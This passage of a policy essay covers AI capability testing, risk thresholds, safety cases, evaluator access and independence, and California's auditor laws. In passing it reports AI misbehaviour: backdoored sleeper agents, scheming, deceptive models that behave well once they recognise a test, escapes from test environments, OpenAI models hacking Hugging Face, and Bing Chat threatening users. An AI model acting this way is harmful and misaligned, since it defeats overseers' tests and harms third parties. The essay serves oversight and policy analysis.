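| Dangerous and cleared | 5 | 35 |
| Safe and cleared | 855 | 855 |
| **Chance that a cleared model is dangerous** | **0.6%** | **3.9%** |

About two-thirds of the models that the better test flags are safe, because there are 19 safe models for every dangerous one and a tenth of the safe ones fail. A regulator who banned every flagged model would ban 95 safe models and 45 dangerous ones.

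The regulator learns little from a pass on the weaker test, which lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 5% to 3.9%. A safe model passes either test 90% of the time, while a dangerous one passes the better test 10% of the time and the weaker test 70% of the time. A safe model is therefore nine times as likely as a dangerous one to pass the better test, but only 1.3 times as likely to pass the weaker one.

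Nobody knows the true base rate, and it will probably change as models improve. If half of all models were dangerous, a model flagged by the better test would have a 90% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed would still have a 10% chance. A regulator should therefore try several plausible base rates and see whether the decision changes. The share of dangerous models that a test catches is easier to estimate, because testers can run the test on models that researchers have made dangerous, such as the sleeper agent. However, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

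### When the risk justifies a restriction

A 32% chance of danger could justify a restriction or be tolerable, depending on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the regulator restricts the model, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it allows the model, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Restricting is cheaper when

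*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. The regulator should then restrict a model that fails the better test (32%) and allow one that passes it (0.6%). It should also allow a model that passes the weaker test (3.9%), though that is close to the cut-off. If a miss were 30 times as bad, the cut-off would be 3.2%, and a pass on the weaker test would no longer be enough. At 1,000 times, the cut-off would be 0.1%, and even a pass on the better test would not be enough.

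A regulator in that position can ask for stronger evidence or find a cheaper measure than a ban. If closer monitoring prevented the same harm at a fifth of the cost, a regulator who considered a miss 19 times as bad as a false ban could justify monitoring when the probability of harm was only 1%. This is one reason for laws to include several levels of duty.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a similar rule for organisations that use AI. An organisation would act when its confidence in a decision exceeds a threshold based on the stakes and on how much worse one possible error is than another. Srivastava and Sah do not specify the threshold but insist that organisations fix it in advance. A manager who has already seen the test results can choose a threshold that allows the launch.

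Choosing *F* and *M* is a political judgement. Experts can estimate how many people an attack might kill, or how many patients would wait longer for a useful medical tool, but they have no special authority to decide how many delayed treatments are acceptable in exchange for a slightly smaller chance of an attack. Elected legislators should set these values in public, at least as ranges, and the regulator should apply them to individual models. Evaluators should report error rates but not set the cut-off.

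Developers are badly placed to weigh false alarms against misses for everyone else, because they lose sales from a false alarm while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some stakeholders will accept more unnecessary audits, while others will accept a greater number of dangerous systems escaping scrutiny. Google DeepMind has written that society should decide whether a harm is severe. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reply that until society agrees on a definition, the company must state what scale of harm its safety claims cover. For their own review, they chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

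### Staged testing and warning levels

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If the 140 models that the better test flagged take another test with the same error rates, about 41 dangerous models and 10 safe ones will fail again. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous rises from 32% after one test to 81% after two, and the regulator has to pay for the second test on only 140 of the 1,000 models.

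The drawback is that about ten dangerous models get through instead of five. A regulator can compensate by making the first test stricter. If it caught 98% of dangerous models and flagged 30% of safe ones, 334 models would go on to the second test, and the two stages together would miss about six dangerous models. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated errors, but a model that hides its abilities from one test may well hide them from the other.

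A warning level is a lower threshold that triggers closer study before a model reaches the dangerous level. Like the safety margin in the EU Code, it has to leave room for hidden abilities and later progress, and also for chance error. In the earlier example, the legal line was 65% and the chance error was about 10 points. If scores were likely to rise five points before the next test, the warning level should be 50% or lower, and the model that scored 60% would have triggered it.

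Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

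Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) applies the method under an earlier version of the framework. The model stayed below the alert thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Its predecessor had already crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so the company ran additional tests in that area on the new model, with and without its extended reasoning mode. The new model was better at hacking and also crossed the alert threshold, but the company judged that it did not reach the critical level.

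The alert worked as a warning level should, prompting more testing without blocking the release. However, the card does not state how far the model was below the critical level, so a regulator could not use it to judge how soon a successor might reach that level. The framework also allows the company to move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but seems far from the critical level. This may be sensible when the threshold was too cautious, but it leaves the company in control of its own warning level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, considers the latest version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

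In August 2026, OpenAI had to act on an unclear test result. Its "critical" cybersecurity level covers models that can, for example, find unknown flaws in secure systems with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out this level, though it had not classified the model as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company applied its strictest security rules to work involving Astra and paused the work that did not yet meet them. The cost rule supports this response if a few weeks' delay does far less harm than letting a model with critical hacking abilities escape or reach people who would misuse it.

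### Re-testing on a schedule

A warning level works only if the next test comes before the model reaches the dangerous level. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every seven months, the best models will handle tasks about 1.8 times as long after six months. A warning level set at half the dangerous task length would therefore be just low enough for testing every six months, with almost no room for measurement error.

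Progress can also come in jumps, as it did when OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores rose between July and September. A company that tested every six months and allowed a ten-point margin would have noticed that rise too late. Google DeepMind therefore tests at regular intervals and whenever it detects a large jump in capability. After each round of further training, it checks whether the model's general ability has risen materially, and it may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It repeats the full assessment if the new abilities could undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable.

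According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. These triggers matter because a company can give an existing model web access or better tools without calling it a new model.

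### Safety cases

A regulator also has to combine test results with evidence about safeguards, likely users and monitoring. A safety case does this in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. Readers of a safety case can see which claims its conclusion depends on and challenge them one at a time, which a list of scores does not allow.

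Google DeepMind wrote one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests on stand-in tasks showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

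Barrett and colleagues spent three months reviewing the case, with six people each working on it about a day a week. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, but they found counterexamples to its claim that a dangerous AI would need expert stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, and an AI with permission to install updates could cause similar damage without it. A model could therefore fail every stealth test and still be dangerous.

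The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked these abilities than if it had them, which is the same reasoning used to compare the two tests above. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that the results gave only weak support to the company's stronger claims. Barrett and colleagues found the exercise useful for examining the evidence from different angles, although its outputs did not directly help them reach their conclusions.

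They also asked when the case would expire. It relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which Google DeepMind is working to increase because it makes models more useful. They want each case to state which observations would make it invalid. A regulator could add an expiry date, so that the developer has to renew the argument even if nobody notices a problem.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company wants these structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward), but it admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release, according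 to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reviews at each stage let a company accept more uncertainty while a model is isolated and demand stronger evidence as more people gain access.

### Objections to numerical thresholds

Many companies define their thresholds without numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic defined only one of its capability thresholds quantitatively and did not explain how it would measure that one. Others depended on judgements such as whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make weapons. Supporters of numerical thresholds argue that outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold that is not precisely defined.

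The main objection is that the available numbers are guesses. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to build common thresholds from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, so the total harm is $100 million. If a new model raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total would be $225 million, of which the model would account for $125 million. If the success rate rose only to 2.5%, the model's share would be $87.5 million, so an error of half a percentage point in one guess would change the answer by 30%.

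Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They take worldwide cybercrime losses as roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and most of the other figures are their own assumptions. A company that decides by discussion makes the same guesses without writing them down. Anterola and colleagues argue that an explicit calculation lets an auditor see which assumptions matter and can be improved as better data arrive.

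Another objection is that a capability score leaves out the circumstances in which people use a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds often neglect the threat landscape, which affects both how harm occurs and how great the risk is. It reports that researchers have recently tried to remedy this with quantitative risk tiers and models of specific scenarios. Anterola and colleagues include one such factor, a multiplier for how the company releases the model. If limiting access to trusted customers led to a fifth of the harm of public access, the $125 million in the example would fall to $25 million. They consider their evidence for the effect of release conditions the weakest part of the cyber model.

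Companies also choose different baselines. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that many compare a new model with existing AI systems, which can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Small increases in risk can then add up, as they can under the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models. A fixed baseline without AI, as in the expected-harm calculation, prevents this, but it can lead a regulator to restrict a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

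For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. A regulator can still decide without knowing the probability of danger by comparing how bad each error would be. If missing a real danger would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, this comparison favours restriction unless the evidence puts the probability below 0.1%.

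## Who runs the evaluations and when their reports can be relied on

The error rates behind any threshold depend partly on who did the testing and how closely they could examine the model. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators all test AI models, but they differ in what they can see, who pays them and who decides what the public learns.

### Developers, governments and outside groups

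| Tester | What it can see | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | The developer | The developer |
| UK and US government institutes | What the developer agrees to show | Taxpayers | The government |
| EU AI Office | Whatever the developer's own staff can see, if the Commission uses its formal powers | Taxpayers | The Commission |
| Independent evaluator | What the developer agrees to show | Developers, donors or both | The evaluator or the developer, depending on their agreement |

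A developer's staff know the model best and can test it for months before release, but they work for the company that would lose money from a bad result. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing this year's escapes from their test environments, but points out that people outside the companies could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

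The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, test models before release with the developers' consent. They don't need developers' money, but they do need their permission for future tests. Governments can also withhold details of their evaluations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised a White House framework for evaluating frontier models because it would not disclose which companies it covers, what criteria it uses or how it reaches its conclusions. A regulator could still act on such results, but outside researchers could not check them.

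Independent evaluators include nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio. Only a few dozen such organisations exist worldwide, according to an estimate that NPR quotes. Some publish full reports on their websites. In other cases the public sees only a short passage in the developer's system card, often with few details of how the evaluator reached the result.

### What access lets a tester find

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) classifies testers' access by how much of the model they can see, what the developer discloses about it and how long the test lasts.

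A tester without early access has to use the public version of the model. Refusals can hide what the model is able to do, and usage limits may prevent the tester from running enough tasks for a precise score. If the model is dangerous, the public already has access to it by the time it is tested. The company can also restrict the tester's account, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out.

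With black-box access, a tester can question the model before release but cannot see its internal computations. The tests are much more informative if the developer also turns off the filters, shows the model's written reasoning and supplies a version never trained to refuse. For example, the ordinary version may refuse to explain how to make a toxin. If the unrestricted version explains it correctly, only the safeguards are keeping the information from the public. If its explanation is wrong, the model may lack the knowledge. Black-box testing still covers only a tiny share of possible prompts, so it can easily miss a hidden trigger like the sleeper agent's.

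Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes". A tester who sees the probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single run, although longer answers take more work. Grey-box access can also include training the model further on the tester's own data, which can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't.

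White-box access lets an outsider examine all of a model's internal computations, for example by using probes or searching for circuits. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator, argues that outsiders now need this access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, though they could survey only public information. The Commission has since gained the power to demand this access in the EU.

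Evaluators can answer some questions only with the developer's documents. The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because its instructions forbade an answer. A list of the topics the developer removed from the training data suggests where to look for gaps in the model's knowledge. Internal test results would let an outsider check whether the company published only its most reassuring figures. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR only a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Documents cannot replace access to the model, because a backdoor can be very hard to find from outside even with all the training data.

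Time matters as much as either. Under the EU Code, 20 business days is suitable for most tests, but Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra. It reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days, NPR reports. With so little time, testers mostly run tools they already have and find obvious problems. They can rarely build a new test or repeat one that failed.

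Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak a method for bypassing the safeguards, reconstruct part of the model's design or carry know-how to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers accounts that expire, and having them sign confidentiality agreements. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with large gains in ability, and white-box access where the release decision depends on the test. They consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" for leading companies today.

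A confidentiality agreement may give an evaluator more access but limit what they can publish. The proposal does not resolve this problem, so a regulator should ask what the agreement forbids the evaluator from publishing.

### What a usable report states

Leading AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the evaluators' results useful. An evaluator working inside a company could read every file and still give a regulator nothing to act on if she reported only that she had found no major concerns.

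Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. For example, a model's poor score on 100 multiple-choice questions about viruses supports a claim about its performance on those questions and perhaps similar ones, but not the claim that it could not help someone in a laboratory.

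A regulator who has to defend a decision would need an evaluation report to state at least:

- which version of the model the evaluator tested, when, and how it differs from the one on sale
- which safeguards were on, and which tools and settings the model had
- what access, documents and time the evaluator received, and what the developer refused
- what the test measured, and which risk or legal threshold it bears on
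- the number of tasks and runs, the margin of error, and how the evaluator checked the grading
- any sign that the model recognised the test
- what the evaluator planned to test but did not
- who paid, what other business the evaluator has with the developer, and whether the developer could change or block the report

Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that covers test conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's four-day testing period is public knowledge because SecureBio disclosed it under this standard. Without the disclosure, a regulator might have given SecureBio's findings the same weight as those of a month-long test.

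Even a complete report is evidence only about the version evaluated. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a system that passed last month may behave differently after an update.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

Most evaluators need something from the companies they assess. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

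Refusing fees does not remove this pressure. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with company employees. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that the investigators also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. None of this is evidence that METR softened its findings, but it shows how hard it is to investigate a leading developer without the developer's help.

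Commercial firms can have larger interests at stake. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote the use of Anthropic's products. NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Sellers of bonds paid the agencies that rated them and could shop around for the rating they wanted. The same practice would distort AI tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one evaluator's test. If its developer commissions five independent tests and publishes only the best result, the chance that it has a pass to publish is

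1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The comparison with bond ratings is imperfect. Bond sellers needed a rating because many investors could buy only highly rated bonds. Few AI developers have to buy an evaluation, so today's evaluators mostly fear losing access to models. A law that requires audits but lets developers choose the auditor would bring AI closer to the bond market and could make the conflict of interest worse, because every developer would need a pass and could look for the most lenient auditor.

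### Proposed remedies

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators through a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. This would keep an evaluator from losing fees over a harsh report, but the developer could still refuse it access next time. The fund would work better if its managers, or the state, also assigned evaluators to developers.

Licensing would let a government set standards of skill and independence and remove evaluators who fall short. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would license private verifiers nationally. CAISI could do all the testing instead, but *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues against this because adequate tests do not exist yet and several competing groups could develop them faster. That is a reasonable case for private research, but the lack of adequate tests also means that a licence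 issued now would certify skill in an immature science. Few candidates for a licence would be free of ties to the industry. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with AI companies during their careers.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. In the example of five tests, the regulator would see four or five warnings on average if all the results were published. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because evaluators who use similar methods tend to miss the same things. Having more evaluators also means more people could leak the company's secrets.

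Giving evaluators editorial control is probably the easiest remedy, since a company can grant it in the contract. Some findings, such as a working method for bypassing safeguards, should not be made public. A sensible rule would give the regulator the full report and require the evaluator to state in the published version what it removed and why.

### What governments have adopted

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, though an evaluator may still hope for repeat business.

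Hiring a verifier is voluntary for developers under SB 813. They have an incentive to do so because an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The agency may suspend a verifier for conflicts of interest, poor records or misleading reports.

The second law creates a public registry of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law from January 2029, and the public will be able to report their misconduct. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and that their reports must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations. Auditors may not have business interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their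 objectivity. The agency will have to decide whether this rule excludes firms that also promote the developer's products. Because the registry covers audits of compliance with state law, a test of what a model can do may fall outside it.

Nine days later Newsom issued an order to speed up both laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for the verifiers' criteria to May 2027 and for the registry to December 2027. It also calls for expert advice on stronger measures, including verifiers stationed inside AI companies.

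The experts' November recommendations call for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licences of verifiers who lost their independence. The experts also asked it to consider assigning evaluators itself, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient one. The recommendations will be binding only if the legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes them.

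California already requires independent audits in one narrow area. A law that Newsom signed on 10 September requires operators of companion chatbots to commission child-safety audits, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called it the industry's agreement to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Evaluators told NPR that there are no uniform rules for how they work with the companies, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. The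 pledge also lets a company choose an auditor instead of an evaluator, and an auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedures without testing a model.

Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. The statement does not require developers to give evaluators access. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, thinks mid-sized countries and California could together use their economic weight to persuade the largest companies to follow such guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects an international framework to be very hard to build before the US has a national one.

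### Would mandatory audits become box-ticking?

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also warn, in guidelines for policymakers, that organisations assessed only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes. A thorough assessment needs experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and they recommend also examining the company's incentives. A company that only wants to comply with the law has little reason to pay for such an assessment.

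Bauer-Kahan replies that companies can also run superficial tests to reassure the public when no law requires testing, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. A recent example partly supports her, since SecureBio's four days with Astra came from a voluntary arrangement. Siegel-Singh proposes that evaluators share their work so that others can judge its quality, which would make a superficial audit embarrassing for the firm that signed it.

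Box-ticking is most likely under a law that requires only proof that an audit took place. California's voluntary system has a similar weakness, because a company could buy a shallow audit mainly to show a court. A law could instead set a minimum testing time and require companies to provide a version without safeguards and publish the results. Even a company that did only the minimum would then have to give its evaluators 20 business days with the unrestricted model.

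## Whether regulation must wait for better benchmarks and explanations

Auditors enforcing an AI law would have to use today's tests, many of which are weak. Some politicians, investors and researchers conclude that lawmakers should wait until the science improves. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and wrote that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to rely on existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both men and argues against waiting.

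The claim that sound benchmarks and explanations must come first can mean three different things:

- Governments should make no rules for AI until the science is ready.
- Governments should not attach duties or bans to a threshold until they can measure it well.
- Regulators should not vouch that a system is safe until tests or explanations can justify it.

Someone may want companies to start reporting accidents immediately and still doubt that any regulator can certify a chatbot as safe. The Senate roadmap and the Action Plan mainly recommend research and are compatible with all three claims.

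### The case for waiting

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to those risks if they wait.

A badly chosen threshold burdens the wrong developers. As more models exceed the AI Act's computation threshold, a company with a large, fairly harmless model could have to pay for weeks of testing, while a company with a smaller model that is better at hacking would not, unless the Commission designates that model as posing systemic risk.

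A law can also lock in a poor test. If the EU had written the popular benchmarks of 2024 into the AI Act, developers could now meet their legal duty with tests like the six that Prandi and colleagues examined, which hardly cover weapons. A developer that passed could tell a court it had complied, and would have less reason to pay for better tests. Legislators can take years to amend a statute, but the best models outgrew ARC-AGI-3 within months.

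EU legislators avoided this mistake for general-purpose models by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods and leaving the details to the Code, which is easier to revise. The risk that a test written into law may become outdated is therefore a good reason to keep particular tests out of statutes, but it is a weak argument against legislating at all.

The EU did wait in the case of hiring tools and other listed uses, postponing the AI Act's duties for them. Employers can keep using these tools in the meantime, so job applicants bear the risk of the delay.

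Waiting for better benchmarks and explanations puts the burden of proof on the people who want a rule. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, points to the opposite default, the precautionary principle, under which a technology's promoters must show that its benefits justify its spread. The study found that state policy reports hardly considered slowing or refusing AI adoption.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reject the precautionary principle for the most extreme risks, partly because there is no past data to estimate their probability from. But the same lack of data means nobody can show that the probability is low. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a middle course called adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, watch the results and revise the rules.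 On this view, speculative claims alone cannot justify broad restrictions.

### Rules that produce the missing evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive AI rule, though not always a decisive one. They reject it as a reason to postpone process rules, because these rules supply the missing evidence.

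They list 15 measures of this kind, including model registration, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, monitoring after release, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine. The US and the UK had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI. California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents.

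Without such rules, companies have reasons not to collect or share evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers that staff notice, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court.

Contracts can also prevent testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school, with AI governance experts on its faculty, that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review". The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Such a clause would conflict with procurement rules if a US federal agency were buying a high-stakes system. Under the Trump administration's 2025 guidance, agencies must test high-impact AI under realistic conditions before they use it, assess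 its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The administration imposed these process rules on its own agencies without waiting for mature benchmarks.

A record without failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had been an independent trial, nine successes would have ruled out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence.

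Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning that interested parties can always ask for more studies. But by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, whereas the evidence that AI could cause mass casualties is still mostly indirect.

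Casper and colleagues also answer the objections that process rules are burdensome and lead to heavier regulation. They point out that the leading developers have already promised to do the most expensive things on the list. They add that if the reports later persuade lawmakers to go further, those lawmakers will be acting on evidence, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

Their reply on cost is more convincing for OpenAI or Google than for a small developer, because an outside risk assessment is expensive even if registering a model is cheap. Process rules can also produce reports that contain little evidence. A regulator who receives 50 reports based on saturated benchmarks will learn little from them, so a disclosure rule should require developers to describe their test conditions as well as their scores.

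### How strong the evidence must be

Casper and colleagues directed part of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 colleagues, who wrote that the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues found the article's milestones too vague to act on. They also objected that five of its authors had business ties that the article did not disclose.

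In 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a fuller set of proposals, this time listing ties to AI companies. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make major companies disclose more about their safety practices, and collect reports of harm from AI in use. They also want legal protection for outside researchers who break a product's terms of service to test it in good faith. These proposals resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues want.

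The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence should justify a ban or another burdensome restriction. The standard should not be equally high for all such rules, because some errors do far more harm than others. It is reasonable to require strong evidence before permanently banning a useful product that might do modest harm, but not before a two-week pause on a model that might help someone build a weapon.

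Bommasani and colleagues also favour if-then rules, in which governments decide in advance how they will respond if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on the response. These rules need a usable test when the danger arrives, but legislators can pass them before the test exists.

In a later paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani distinguishes rigorous evidence from scientific consensus, which is general agreement among experts built on such evidence over time. He finds many sources of evidence on AI but no established process for forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on the task, using lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting, express uncertainty on fixed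 scales and publish dissenting comments.

Governments could wait a long time for a consensus of this kind. The IPCC, for example, produced six assessment reports in its first 37 years. Bommasani acknowledges that consensus often emerges slowly and wants researchers to speed it up, but he does not make it a condition for acting.

Another worry is that companies will control the evidence governments are waiting for. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But citations do not measure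 influence, and companies can also influence regulators in other ways, such as lobbying. Companies can also leave unpublished test results out of their comments, so regulators would need a disclosure rule or a formal request to get them.

### Whether any benchmark can justify a safety guarantee

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, doubt that better benchmarks would let regulators vouch for an AI system's safety. Their argument runs as follows:

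1. When regulators approve a car or a drug, they use the cases they tested to predict the cases they did not.
2. These predictions depend on a causal theory. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a 50 km/h crash should also protect them at lower speeds.
3. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models. A model adjusts billions of weights to fit its training data and may come to rely on coincidences in that data.
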